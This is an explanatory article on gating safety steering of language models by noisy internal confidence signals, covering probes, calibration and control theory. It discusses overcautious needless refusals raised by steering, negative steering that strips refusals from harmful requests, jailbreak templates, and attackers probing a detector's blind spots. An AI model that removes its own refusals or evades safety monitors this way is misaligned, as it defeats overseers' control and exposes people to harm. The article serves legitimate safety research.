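# Should Runtime Safety Interventions on Language Models Be Gated by Noisy Internal Confidence Signals?

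## How a gated safety intervention works

A runtime intervention changes a language model's computation or output while the model is answering, without retraining it. Developers use such interventions to make a model refuse dangerous requests, admit ignorance or stop inventing facts. Some interventions are the same for every request. In a *gated* intervention, software computes a number called the *confidence signal* from the model's internal state or output probabilities, and uses it to set the intervention's strength. The signal is an estimate and can be wrong. Stochastic control theory, the mathematics of regulating a system using noisy measurements, includes results on when acting on such estimates helps and when it does harm. These results provide predictions that experiments on language models can test.

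Suppose a user asks a model for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) classes this request as harmful, though the user could be an apprentice locksmith or a hobbyist rather than a burglar. Before the model writes anything, a *probe*, a small classifier that developers train on the model's internals, scores the request at 0.62 on a scale where 1 means certainly harmful. Software uses this score to set how strongly to push the model towards refusal. With a weak push, the model might explain only how such locks work, while with a strong push it declines.

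Bosco and Srinivasan built a defence much like this in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026). Their probe scores each prompt once. If the score passes a threshold, the software steers the model towards refusal for the whole answer. Otherwise, the model runs as usual.

### Activations, steering and refusal

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of *layers*, each of which adds its own contribution. The list at a given layer is the token's *activation* at that layer. Qwen3-4B, the small open model that Itai and colleagues mainly studied, has 36 layers and activations of 2,560 numbers. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

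A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Bosco and Srinivasan trained their probe on harmful and benign prompts. They put some prompts of both kinds in jailbreak templates, which are wordings designed to stop a model from refusing, so that the probe could not tell harmful prompts from benign ones just by detecting a template.

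The push itself is an addition:

h' = h + a·v

Here h is the activation, v is the *steering vector*, a fixed direction, and a is the *steering strength*. To compute v, researchers usually run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. Subtracting the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones gives a direction that points towards refusal. A positive strength makes the model refuse even harmless requests, and a negative strength makes it stop refusing harmful ones. Steering too strongly can make the text collapse into repetition or similar failures. Itai and colleagues tried strengths from 2 to 32 in both directions and settled on 16, which changed behaviour most while seldom causing such failures.

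In Bosco and Srinivasan's experiments, the probe's own weights did not work as the steering vector. The direction that best distinguished harmful prompts from benign ones failed to control refusal when amplified. A gated intervention therefore has two parts that can fail separately, a detector and a steering push. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) describes another system of this type, in which the developers build the hazard detector and the push independently and freeze both before testing.

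*Refusal* here means declining because an answer could do harm, and *abstention* means declining because the question is unclear or the model lacks the knowledge. Itai and colleagues call all of these "abstention", with some reason, since steering along the direction for any one cause also shifted behaviour on the others. They score each intervention by how often the model declines when it should and how often it declines a question it could have answered. Steering towards abstention tends to raise both rates, and a gate is meant to raise only the first.

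### From a reading to a strength

The *gate* is the rule that turns the signal s into a strength, a = g(s). Under *fixed steering*, g is a constant, so the strength doesn't depend on the signal. The table lists three common alternatives and the strength each gives for two readings of the lock-picking request, using an invented maximum strength of 8.

| Gate | Rule | Strength at s = 0.62 | Strength at s = 0.48 |
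|---|---|---|---|
| On/off | a = 8 if s > 0.5, otherwise 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | a = 8 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Proportional | a = 8s | 5.0 | 3.8 |

A slight rewording of the request could plausibly account for the difference between 0.62 and 0.48. That difference switches the on/off gate between full strength and zero, but changes the proportional gate's strength only slightly. The *gain* measures this sensitivity as the change in strength per unit change in the signal. The proportional gate has a gain of 8 everywhere. The sigmoid gate's gain peaks at 20 in the middle and falls towards the ends. The on/off gate's gain is zero except at the threshold, where its strength jumps.

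*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) uses a sigmoid gate at each token and each steered layer. The gate value g blends the two activations, with weight 1 − g on the original and g on the steered one. When steering simply adds λ·v to the activation h, the blend equals h + gλ·v, which is the steering equation with a = gλ. *Dr. No* (2026), an abstention method for models that read images, also uses a sigmoid gate, with an optional minimum value. When that minimum is set, some steering remains however weak the evidence, so the method combines gated and fixed steering.

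The proportional form has the most direct empirical motivation. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) took harmful prompts that a model had complied with and raised the steering strength until the model refused. The strength at which it refused roughly approximates the *required strength*, which is the best strength for a given input. This value was almost a linear function of the prompt activation's position along the refusal direction, so *AdaSteer* fitted a line and used it as the gate, in effect estimating the required strength from the signal.

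### Two policies under one name

"Confidence gating" can mean gating on the model's confidence in its answer or on the detector's confidence that something is wrong, and the two are nearly opposite.

An *uncertainty-triggered* gate intervenes more when the model's confidence in its answer is low, on the assumption that the model is then more likely to be about to make a mistake. *Latent Reward Steering* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a reasoning model's activations when the token just produced had a low probability, or when a learned score suggests that the reasoning is going badly. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) uses a graded version, capping steering strength at a level that rises with the *entropy* of the next-token probabilities. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when one token has nearly all of it.

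A *detector-triggered* gate intervenes less when the detector is unsure that there is a problem. The lock-picking probe and the sigmoid of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues both drive gates of this kind. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) calls the same policy a "confidence gate" in recommender systems and clinical triage, where the system acts when confidence is above a threshold and otherwise falls back on a safe default. The detector is unsure when its harm reading is near 0.5. A reading of 0.02 is strong evidence that nothing is wrong, so the gate should stay shut.

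The two policies can act in opposite ways in ordinary cases. When a model fluently writes a recipe for poison, its entropy may be low and its harm reading high, so an uncertainty-triggered gate would leave it alone and a detector-triggered gate would intervene strongly. When a model struggles to recall the date of an obscure battle, its entropy may be high and its harm reading low, and the gates would do the reverse, so evidence for one policy is not evidence for the other.

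Some methods combine a risk score with a confidence signal. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to stop an image-captioning model from naming objects that are not in the picture. A detector computes a risk score for each token, and the gate opens to apply a correction when the score is above −0.094. If the model was unsure about the previous token, as measured by high entropy, this threshold drops by up to half its size, to −0.141. A token with a risk score of −0.12 therefore gets no correction if the model was confident about the previous token, and the full correction if it was unsure enough.

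### The control vocabulary, and which loop

Most of the standard terms control engineers use to describe thermostats and autopilots also apply to gated interventions. The *state* is everything about the system that affects what it does next, here the activations and the text so far. The *measurement* is the confidence signal, and the *controller* is the gate. A *disturbance* is anything other than the controller that changes the state, such as the random draw of the next token. *Measurement noise* is the error between the signal and the quantity it is meant to measure.

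The term "noisy" fits a language model oddly. An engineer's sensor is noisy because the instrument is imperfect, whereas software can read every activation exactly. But nobody can read directly from the activations whether the answer will do harm, so the "noise" is an error in interpreting them. This error need not be random or average out to zero, and the same wording may produce the same mistake every time.

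*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) takes the analogy furthest. A proportional controller computes an *error*, the target value minus the measured one, and applies a correction equal to the error times a gain. The paper shows that ordinary steering has this form, with the steering vector as the error and the strength as the gain. But this error is an average over training prompts, so fixed steering applies the same correction to every request. Its gain in the sense defined above, the slope of g, is therefore zero.

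An account of feedback also has to specify what feeds back into what. Nguyen and colleagues run the loop across layers, treating each layer as a time step, so a correction at one layer changes what the next receives. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) runs the loop across tokens. At each token, its controller compares the activation with a target level of alignment, and it is more likely to steer the further the recent text has fallen short of that target. A loop can also run across turns, as when a user meets a refusal and rephrases, or across requests, as when attackers find out what a detector misses and developers move the threshold.

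A gate can have feedback across requests without having it across tokens. Bosco and Srinivasan's defence reads the prompt once and then holds its setting, so nothing in the answer can change it. They designed it this way because the tokens that follow a flagged prompt also score as harmful, so a gate that read every token would keep triggering itself and push whole answers towards refusal. An attacker who revises the prompt after each attempt still creates feedback across requests. From here on, "feedback" means feedback across tokens unless another loop is named.

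### AUC, base rate and matched control

The *AUC* of a signal is the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three benign ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine harmful-benign pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5. On prompts matched for length and sentence structure, Bosco and Srinivasan's harm probe reached 0.99, compared with 0.54 for a classifier that saw only surface features.

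AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all six scores would leave it at 0.89, but a proportional gate would then intervene half as strongly, and an on/off gate with a threshold of 0.5 would never open. A good AUC is therefore a reason to think that a usable gate exists, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular gate is usable.

The *base rate* is the share of cases that need the intervention. Suppose a detector flags 90% of harmful requests and 5% of benign ones. Bosco and Srinivasan tested their defence on 200 harmful and 100 benign prompts per condition. On that mix, this hypothetical detector would raise 185 flags, 180 of them correct. If only 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, the same detector, with the same AUC, would flag 90 harmful requests and 495 benign ones, so about 85% of its interventions would fall on benign requests.

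A *matched control* intervenes as often as the gate does but ignores the signal. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a gate works because it picks the right moments or merely because it intervenes often enough. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) chose at random whether to steer each token. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity achieved by steering all of them, so a gate that steered half of the tokens could get the same result even if its signal were worthless.

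In the captioning experiment, the unsteered model put at least one non-existent object into 53.0% of its captions. A gate with a constant threshold, open at 21% of tokens, reduced this to 32.0%, and letting entropy lower the threshold reduced it to 29.0%. But the entropy-driven gate was open at 58% of tokens, so Alvi and colleagues lowered the constant threshold until its gate was open equally often, which gave 30.5%. Half of the three-point gain therefore came from intervening more and half from the timing. They call the remaining margin modest and give no confidence intervals. Their control still uses the risk score and ignores only the entropy, so the comparison tests the value of the entropy, not of gating as a whole.

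Matching how often the gate and its control intervene may not be enough. *VERS* (2026) describes a gate that leaves a reasoning model unsteered for four steps whenever its probe fires. The random control also skips steps in runs of four, and the two leave 27.8% and 28.2% of steps unsteered, so only the starting points of the runs differ. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) matches side effects instead, comparing a gate with ungated steering at the strength that causes the same collateral damage.

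### The question

Write L(a, x) for the harm that follows when request x meets steering strength a. It has to count both kinds of failure, the dangerous or false answer from too weak a push and the needless refusal or garbled text from too strong a one, and somebody has to decide how they trade off. Three averages over requests then matter:

- for the best fixed strength, the average of L(a, x) at the single a that makes it smallest;
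- for the gate, the average of L(g(s), x);
- for the matched control, the average of L(g(s*), x), where s* is the signal from some other request, drawn at random.

The question is under what conditions the gate's average is lower than both of the others.

If g could be any function, the best gate would always do at least as well as the best fixed strength, because g could be constant. In practice, people build gates from imperfect signals and limited data, and those gates can do worse than the best fixed strength, so the comparison is still worth making.

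When the strength is set once per request, the best fixed strength is a harder test for a gate than the matched control. The matched control assigns strengths without regard to the request, so its harm is an average over fixed strengths, none of which does better than the best one. A gate that beats the best fixed strength therefore beats the matched control too. However, the best fixed strength must first be found, since a gate will look good beside a badly chosen one. The argument fails when the strength varies across tokens, because steering a random half of an answer is not an average of steering all of it and steering none. Eshraghi and colleagues found that such sparse steering kept most of the effect with less loss of fluency, so the matched control may well be the harder test there.

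Even when a gate passes both tests, its benefit may come entirely from its detector. Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge that their defence did no better than a rule that returns a stock refusal whenever the same detector fires.

Results so far are mixed. In *Preemptive Hallucination Control in LLMs Using Representation Engineering with Uncertainty Aware Steering*, Obule (2026) scaled a truthfulness vector by several measures of token uncertainty and compared this with fixed steering. Fixed steering consistently made models choose factual answers more often. Scaling by uncertainty gave modest gains in some configurations, weakened the effect or did harm in many others, and consistently made free-form answers less truthful. Obule attributes the poor results to the uncertainty signals, which corresponded poorly to incorrect content at the steered layers.

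## What internal confidence signals measure and how they err

Whether a gate can beat fixed steering depends first on what its signal measures. People use "confidence" for at least five different measures, and the same answer can score high on one and low on another.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses test prompts built from templates such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" Suppose that the target is a judge, the user is angry about a sentence, and the judge's home number never appeared in the model's training data. The model starts to answer anyway: "You can reach her on 202-". Made-up American phone numbers usually continue with 555, so the model gives that token a probability of 99%, even though its answer will be false and it should have refused the request. The table gives invented but plausible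 readings for this moment.

| Signal | What it tracks | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token entropy | How widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens | 0.08 bits (very low) |
| Correctness probe | Whether the model's answer will be right | Probably wrong |
| Projection on a harm direction | How closely the request resembles known harmful prompts | High |
| Distance from familiar activations | How unusual the input is | Ordinary |
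| Verbalized confidence | How sure the model says it is | 95% |

An uncertainty-triggered gate based on entropy or verbalized confidence would not intervene on this answer. A gate based on the correctness probe would push the model to say it doesn't know, and one based on the harm projection would push it to refuse.

### How developers compute the signals

**Entropy** is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible next token. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.08 bits. High entropy can mean that the model lacks a fact, or only that several phrasings would work equally well. Low entropy doesn't guarantee that an answer is true. *HACK* (2025) examined false answers to questions the models could answer correctly. Depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty, the models gave 9% to 43% of these false answers with high certainty.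 They also gave many correct answers with low certainty.

A **correctness probe** predicts whether an answer will be right. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built one from the activation h at the last token of a question, before the model answers. They computed a direction w in the same way as a steering vector, by subtracting the average for questions that the model got wrong from the average for those it got right. With m as the midpoint of the averages, the score is

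score = (h − m)·w / ‖w‖

and a higher score predicts a correct answer. They trained the probe on trivia questions for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On held-out trivia, a classifier that saw only the text of the question did slightly better, so success there could come from recognising which questions are hard. On three other factual datasets, however, the probe beat the best alternative by 4 to 22 points of AUC (on a scale of 100), which suggests that it also picks up something about the model's own knowledge.

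Simple features of the prompt can account for part of a probe's score. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUC of 0.881, while prompt length alone gave 0.657. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates two abilities that a single AUC can fail to distinguish: recognising hard questions, and telling right from wrong answers to the same question. Early in the reasoning, the activations added little beyond question difficulty in the first task but still helped in the second. Recognising hard questions can be enough for a gate that sets its strength once per request, but a gate that must catch a bad step partway through an answer needs to tell right answers from wrong ones.

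The **projection on a harm or refusal direction** is h·r, where r is the refusal direction described earlier, scaled to length 1. Besides harm, r also captures any other differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. To avoid this, Itai and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that share a template and differ only in the harmful part. Directions from these pairs steered the model more strongly than directions from unrelated datasets did.

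A probe can also detect the wrong part of a refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a probe for "I don't know" answers in Qwen3-1.7B. Nearly all of those answers began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and the probe mostly detected that the model was about to write this opening. Such a signal is of little use to a gate, which has to act when the model is about to give an answer it should withhold.

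**Distance from familiar activations** compares h with a reference set of ordinary activations. A common version is the Mahalanobis distance, √((h − c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − c)), where c is the average of the reference set and S is its covariance matrix. Using S⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions where ordinary activations vary a lot. This signal tracks novelty, so it can be high for a harmless, easy request and low for the question about the judge, which is ordinary in form. It is best suited to warning that the other signals are operating outside the range in which they have been tested.

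**Verbalized confidence** is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions from two datasets, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to commit to each answer or withdraw it. Ratings on a ten-step verbal scale distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of only 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for a measure based on the probabilities of the answer options. The ratings predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUC, so they seem to reflect the model's readiness to stand by an answer more than whether the answer is right.

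### Calibration error

A signal is *calibrated* if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. To compute the *expected calibration error*, researchers group answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin.

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 42 (70%) are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 (60%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 points and zero, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. If the model instead reported 66% confidence for every answer, its calibration error would be zero, since 66 of the 100 answers are right. But its AUC would be 0.5, because no answer would rank above another.

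### Five kinds of error

*Random noise* changes the reading when nothing relevant has changed. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o the same multiple-choice questions 20 times with the options in different orders, and its confidence varied with the order. Averaging several readings reduces this noise, as does shrinkage, which pulls each reading towards the overall average in proportion to its noise. Neither method corrects a mistake that recurs every time. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models reproduced some of their high-certainty false answers consistently across different settings.

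*Constant bias* makes every reading too high or too low by about the same amount. It leaves the AUC unchanged but puts a fixed threshold in the wrong place. Developers can correct it by comparing readings with outcomes on labelled examples and rescaling. For GPT-4o, Kumaran and colleagues found that the best correction was to divide the model's raw scores by 4.1 before converting them to probabilities, which means the original probabilities were far too extreme. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) reports that four standard rescaling methods substantially reduced calibration error on Llama-3.3-70B without changing any answers.

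*Domain shift* changes how a signal relates to the quantity it is meant to track. The trivia-trained probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues still worked on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" but was close to chance on GSM8K, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. Training on more trivia didn't help, even with over 48,000 questions. Rescaling the scores can't help either, because their order is no longer informative. Developers would need labelled examples from the new domain, or a rule that returns to a fixed setting there. Harm detectors can fail in the same way on unfamiliar kinds of request.

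*Change caused by the intervention* occurs when steering shifts the confidence reading. If a probe computes h·w and the software adds a·v to h, the reading changes by a(v·w), whether or not the answer has become safer or more accurate. If v and w have length 1 and a is 16, the reading shifts by about 3 units when the cosine between v and w is 0.19, and by 12 when it is 0.75. Developers can avoid this problem by taking the reading before steering starts. If the gate needs readings during steering, they can subtract the predicted shift, though later layers may transform the added vector in ways this formula misses.

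*Error induced by an adversary* occurs when someone deliberately chooses inputs that mislead the signal. Average performance on ordinary requests understates this error, so developers have to test the gate against people who are trying to defeat it.

### Evidence that the signals carry usable information

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's internal confidence affects its decision to abstain. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. Their steering vector contrasts two sets of 25 questions. In one set, the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and in the other, the preference was weak. The model had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the vector did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

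On 500 new questions, the model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Part of this effect follows from the design, because the steering vector contrasts strong and weak preferences for answering over abstaining, which is nearly the behaviour the experiment measures.

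Another of their tests avoids that objection. They recorded GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 questions without an option to abstain, then asked the same questions with one. The earlier confidence predicted whether the model would abstain, with a rise of 10 percentage points lowering the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

It predicts whether an answer is correct much less well. A probe on Gemma's activations distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.59. The steering results are consistent with this. Steering Gemma from the most cautious extreme to the least cautious raised the share of questions it answered from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. These figures imply that correct answers rose from about 20% to 50% of all questions, and wrong answers from about 14% to 43%. The additional answers were therefore right about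 half the time, not much less often than the answers Gemma gave at its most cautious.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used an internal signal to set the steering strength for each question in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a probe to predict how often a model would get a question right in 50 attempts. They then tried steering strengths from −2 to 2 on validation questions and recorded the model's average stated confidence at each strength. They used this relationship to choose the strength that would, on average, make the stated confidence equal to the probe's prediction.

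On MATH, a set of competition problems, calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. Miao and Ungar describe the improvement as four- to sevenfold, but these figures give factors of about 4.0, 10.6 and 3.4.

The result shows that the probe's reading contains usable information about accuracy, but the comparison includes neither fixed steering nor a matched control, so it doesn't show that gating was necessary. If a model is overconfident on nearly everything, steering it toward lower confidence with the same strength on every question could remove much of the error. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that constant-strength steering against overconfidence substantially improved calibration in six combinations of model and dataset. In most of them, a moderate strength worked best, and stronger steering either didn't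 help further or made calibration worse. Software could also show users the probe's estimate directly, without steering the model to say it.

### Evidence against relying on self-monitoring

A gate could be simpler if the model reported its own doubts as it worked. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, tested this by having Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 (14.7B) state their confidence after every step of their solutions to mathematics problems. From 15,200 attempts, Theron selected problems that a model solved on some tries and failed on others, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first wrong step in 2,017 flawed solutions. In a blind check of 30 solutions, Theron agreed with Claude's verdict on 28.

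At the first wrong step, the models' average confidence in that step was still between 95.3% and 99.9%. Among steps at the same position in a solution, confidence distinguished steps before the first error from later ones with AUCs of 0.500 to 0.561. Guessing that later steps were more likely to be wrong gave AUCs of 0.69 to 0.74.

The models did respond to doubt when Theron inserted it for them. Theron cut solutions off after the first wrong step, inserted a confidence of either 10% or 95%, and let the model continue. The low figure led to more correct final answers in all four models, but inserting it after a correct step made them abandon sound reasoning. If a monitor inserts doubt whenever it flags a step, and a share p of its flags are right, the expected gain is p·g − (1 − p)·d, where g is the gain from inserting doubt after a wrong step and d is the loss from inserting it after a correct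 one. The expected gain is positive only if p is above d / (g + d).

| Model | Gain on wrong steps (points) | Loss on correct steps (points) | Share of flags that must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3 | 3.5 | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 13.0 | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 | 7.6 | 67% |
| Phi-4 | 22.5 | 18.1 | 45% |

Whether a monitor can reach these levels depends on the base rate. A monitor that catches 90% of wrong steps and flags 5% of correct ones would break even on Llama only if at least about 7% of steps were wrong. The table may also overstate the intervention's benefit, because its gains are relative to an inserted 95%, which itself made some models less likely to recover. For Mistral, the gain over leaving its own figures in place is 1.8 points, about half the gain in the table. The Phi-4 results come from only 25 flawed solutions.

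Theron's findings are about stated confidence, so they don't show whether a probe on the activations would have caught the errors. Miao and Ungar's results give some reason to think it might. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found almost no overlap between the direction that predicts accuracy and the one that predicts stated confidence (cosine below 0.04). The prompt also mattered. Directions for high confidence and high accuracy had a cosine of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same response, as Theron's models did.

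### Do ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm share a direction?

Itai and colleagues computed separate directions for ambiguous questions, questions about things the model could not know, and harmful requests, using 64 pairs of prompts for each. At the layers where steering worked best in Qwen3-4B, the cosine similarity was 0.19 between the directions for missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. Random directions would give values within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is real but small. This suggests that a gate would need more than one direction to detect and steer these different reasons to abstain.

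The model was tested on 128 pairs for each of three causes of abstention: ambiguity, lack of knowledge and harm. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model less likely to abstain when it lacked knowledge but hardly affected its refusal of harmful requests. Steering along either of the other two directions changed behaviour for all three causes. Weakening a safety refusal can therefore also weaken a model's admission of ignorance. In one case, the model was asked who played a character who did not exist. It at first said that it could not recall such a character, but after the harm direction was subtracted, it named an invented actress.

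Son and colleagues found much more overlap. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts, each with a question the model could not answer, a request it should refuse, and an acceptable version of each. Across six models, three of them fine-tuned versions of the others, the directions for missing knowledge and harm had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where the two directions were most similar.

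The choice of prompts may explain much of the disagreement. Son and colleagues kept only prompt sets in which all six models refused both prompts they were meant to refuse and answered both acceptable versions. Their directions therefore contrast refusing with answering, as well as one kind of question with another. Refusing is common to both causes. Itai and colleagues did not select prompts by how the model responded. The two groups also studied different models and chose their layers differently, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

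The signals overlapped heavily but were not interchangeable. When Son and colleagues trained a probe to detect harmful requests and tested it on missing knowledge, it was right 80% to 86% of the time. A probe trained on missing knowledge was right only 58% to 63% of the time on harmful requests, where guessing would give 50%, so it would be nearly useless as a gate for them.

Ambiguity is harder to isolate. Nikas and colleagues computed ambiguity directions from pairs of ambiguous and clarified sentences. Steering along these directions changed models' judgements of ambiguous sentences more than of clear ones, but the effect was weak and calibration improved only occasionally. On open-ended questions, steering lowered Llama-3.3-70B's calibration error from 0.543 to 0.458 on a scale from 0 to 1, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 0.127. Nikas and colleagues did not separate ambiguity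 from uncertainty or difficulty, so their ambiguity directions may partly measure either.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, with safety refusals grouped apart from refusals over missing capabilities or unclear requests. Steering along any of these directions had much the same effect, increasing both justified and needless refusals. A gate may therefore be able to identify why a model should refuse, but the steering it triggers makes the model more likely to refuse for any of these reasons.

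## When a noisy estimate may be treated as exact

The simplest way to use an unreliable signal is to treat it as exact. In some control problems this is the best possible policy, if the controller acts on its best estimate of the relevant quantity rather than the raw reading. Control theorists call this property *certainty equivalence*. *Certainty equivalence* (2024), a set of lecture notes on stochastic control, traces the term to the economist Herbert Simon in 1956.

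### The theorem and its premises

Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, considered a planner who acts over several periods under uncertainty. The ideal plan is a strategy, a rule for how each later action will depend on what the planner knows by then, and such strategies are usually hard to compute. Theil showed that under certain conditions the planner can find the best action for the first period by replacing every uncertain quantity with its mean and solving the resulting problem. This method gives only the first action. By the next period the planner knows more, and has to update the means and solve the problem again.

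*"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* (Hansen and Sargent, 2004) describes the theorem as two separate steps. The decision-maker first works out what they would do if the future were certain, then substitutes the best available forecasts for the unknown values. A gated language model departs to some degree from each of the theorem's four main premises.

| Premise | Meaning | How a gated language model departs from it |
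|---|---|---|
| Linear dynamics | The next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the action and a random shock | Later layers transform the steering vector non-linearly, and strong steering can make the text collapse |
| Quadratic cost | Cost grows with the square of the error, equally in both directions | A missed harm and a needless refusal rarely cost the same |
| Additive noise | Errors add to the state or the reading, and their size does not depend on the action | Steering can shift the signal that the gate reads |
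| Known model | The designer knows the dynamics and the variance of the noise | Developers estimate both from examples that may not resemble real requests |

A gate that sets its strength once per request largely escapes the first problem, because a single decision has no dynamics.

Under these premises, random shocks make outcomes worse without changing the best rule. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, an online economics lecture, gives an example in which a controller tries to keep a number close to zero. Each period, the number is multiplied by 0.9, and then the controller's push and a random shock are added. The penalty is the square of the number plus the square of the push. The best push is about −0.52 times the current number whether the shocks have a standard deviation of 0 or 3, but the expected penalty from the shocks rises from zero to about 250.

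The controller in this example can observe the number exactly, whereas a gate cannot observe the required strength. The *separation principle* extends the result to noisy measurements by dividing the design into an estimator and a control rule. In their lecture slides *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström write the best controller as u = −K x̂, where u is the action, x̂ is the estimated state and K is the control gain. The estimate comes from a *Kalman filter*, which updates it with each new measurement and gives noisier measurements less weight. The costs affect only K, and the measurement noise affects only the filter. Designers can therefore work on the two parts separately, but they have to build both. Applying K directly to the measurement would leave out the filter, the only part that allows for noise.

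"Use the average" is also ambiguous, because the result depends on the scale used for averaging. Suppose that a request needs a strength of 8 times its severity, and that severities of 0.50 and 0.98 are equally likely given the evidence. Their average is 0.74, which gives a strength of 5.9. But many probes work internally with log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)) for a severity s. On that scale the two values are 0 and 3.9, and their average converts back to a severity of 0.875, which gives a strength of 7.0.

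Van de Water and Willems (1981), in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, found this ambiguity in earlier attempts to define the property. They resolved it by working out the best action for each possibility, then averaging those actions, weighted by the probability of each possibility given the observations. In the example, the best strengths are 4.0 and 7.84, and their average is 5.9 whichever scale the designer uses.

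### How much to trust one reading

When loss is the squared error, the best single action is the mean of whatever the decision-maker is uncertain about. For any strength a and required strength x,

E[(a − x)²] = (a − mean of x)² + variance of x

and the choice of a affects only the first term. A gate should therefore use the mean of x *given the reading*. Finding that mean requires shrinkage.

Let x and the signal y both stand for deviations from their averages. Suppose that y = x + n, where the noise n averages zero and is unrelated to x. Call the variance of the required strength Vx and the variance of the noise Vn. A gate with gain k adds ky to the average required strength, so its error is ky − x = (k − 1)x + kn, and its expected loss is

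L(k) = (1 − k)²Vx + k²Vn

The first term is the loss from responding too little to real differences between requests, and the second is the loss from responding to noise. Fixed steering has k = 0 and loses Vx. Using the raw signal means k = 1 and loses Vn. The raw signal is therefore better than fixed steering only if the noise varies less than the required strength does. Setting the derivative of L to zero gives the best gain and its loss:

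k* = Vx / (Vx + Vn)

L(k*) = VxVn / (Vx + Vn)

A gate beats fixed steering when L(k) is below Vx. This simplifies to k²(Vx + Vn) < 2kVx, or 0 < k < 2k*. Above 2k*, the gate does worse than ignoring the signal. The table shows this for Vx = 0.25 and two noise levels.

| | Vn = 1 | Vn = 0.0625 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with the best fixed strength | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Loss with the raw signal (gain 1) | 1.00 | 0.0625 |
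| Best gain, k* | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Loss with the best gain | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Gain at which gating stops helping, 2k* | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Loss of a matched control for the raw signal | 1.50 | 0.56 |

Suppose the average required strength is 4 and a request gives a reading of 5. The gate should use a strength of 4.2 with the noisier signal and 4.8 with the more accurate one. Even the best gate using the noisier signal removes only a fifth of the loss from fixed steering. In general, the best gate removes a share k* of that loss, where k* is the squared correlation between the signal and the required strength.

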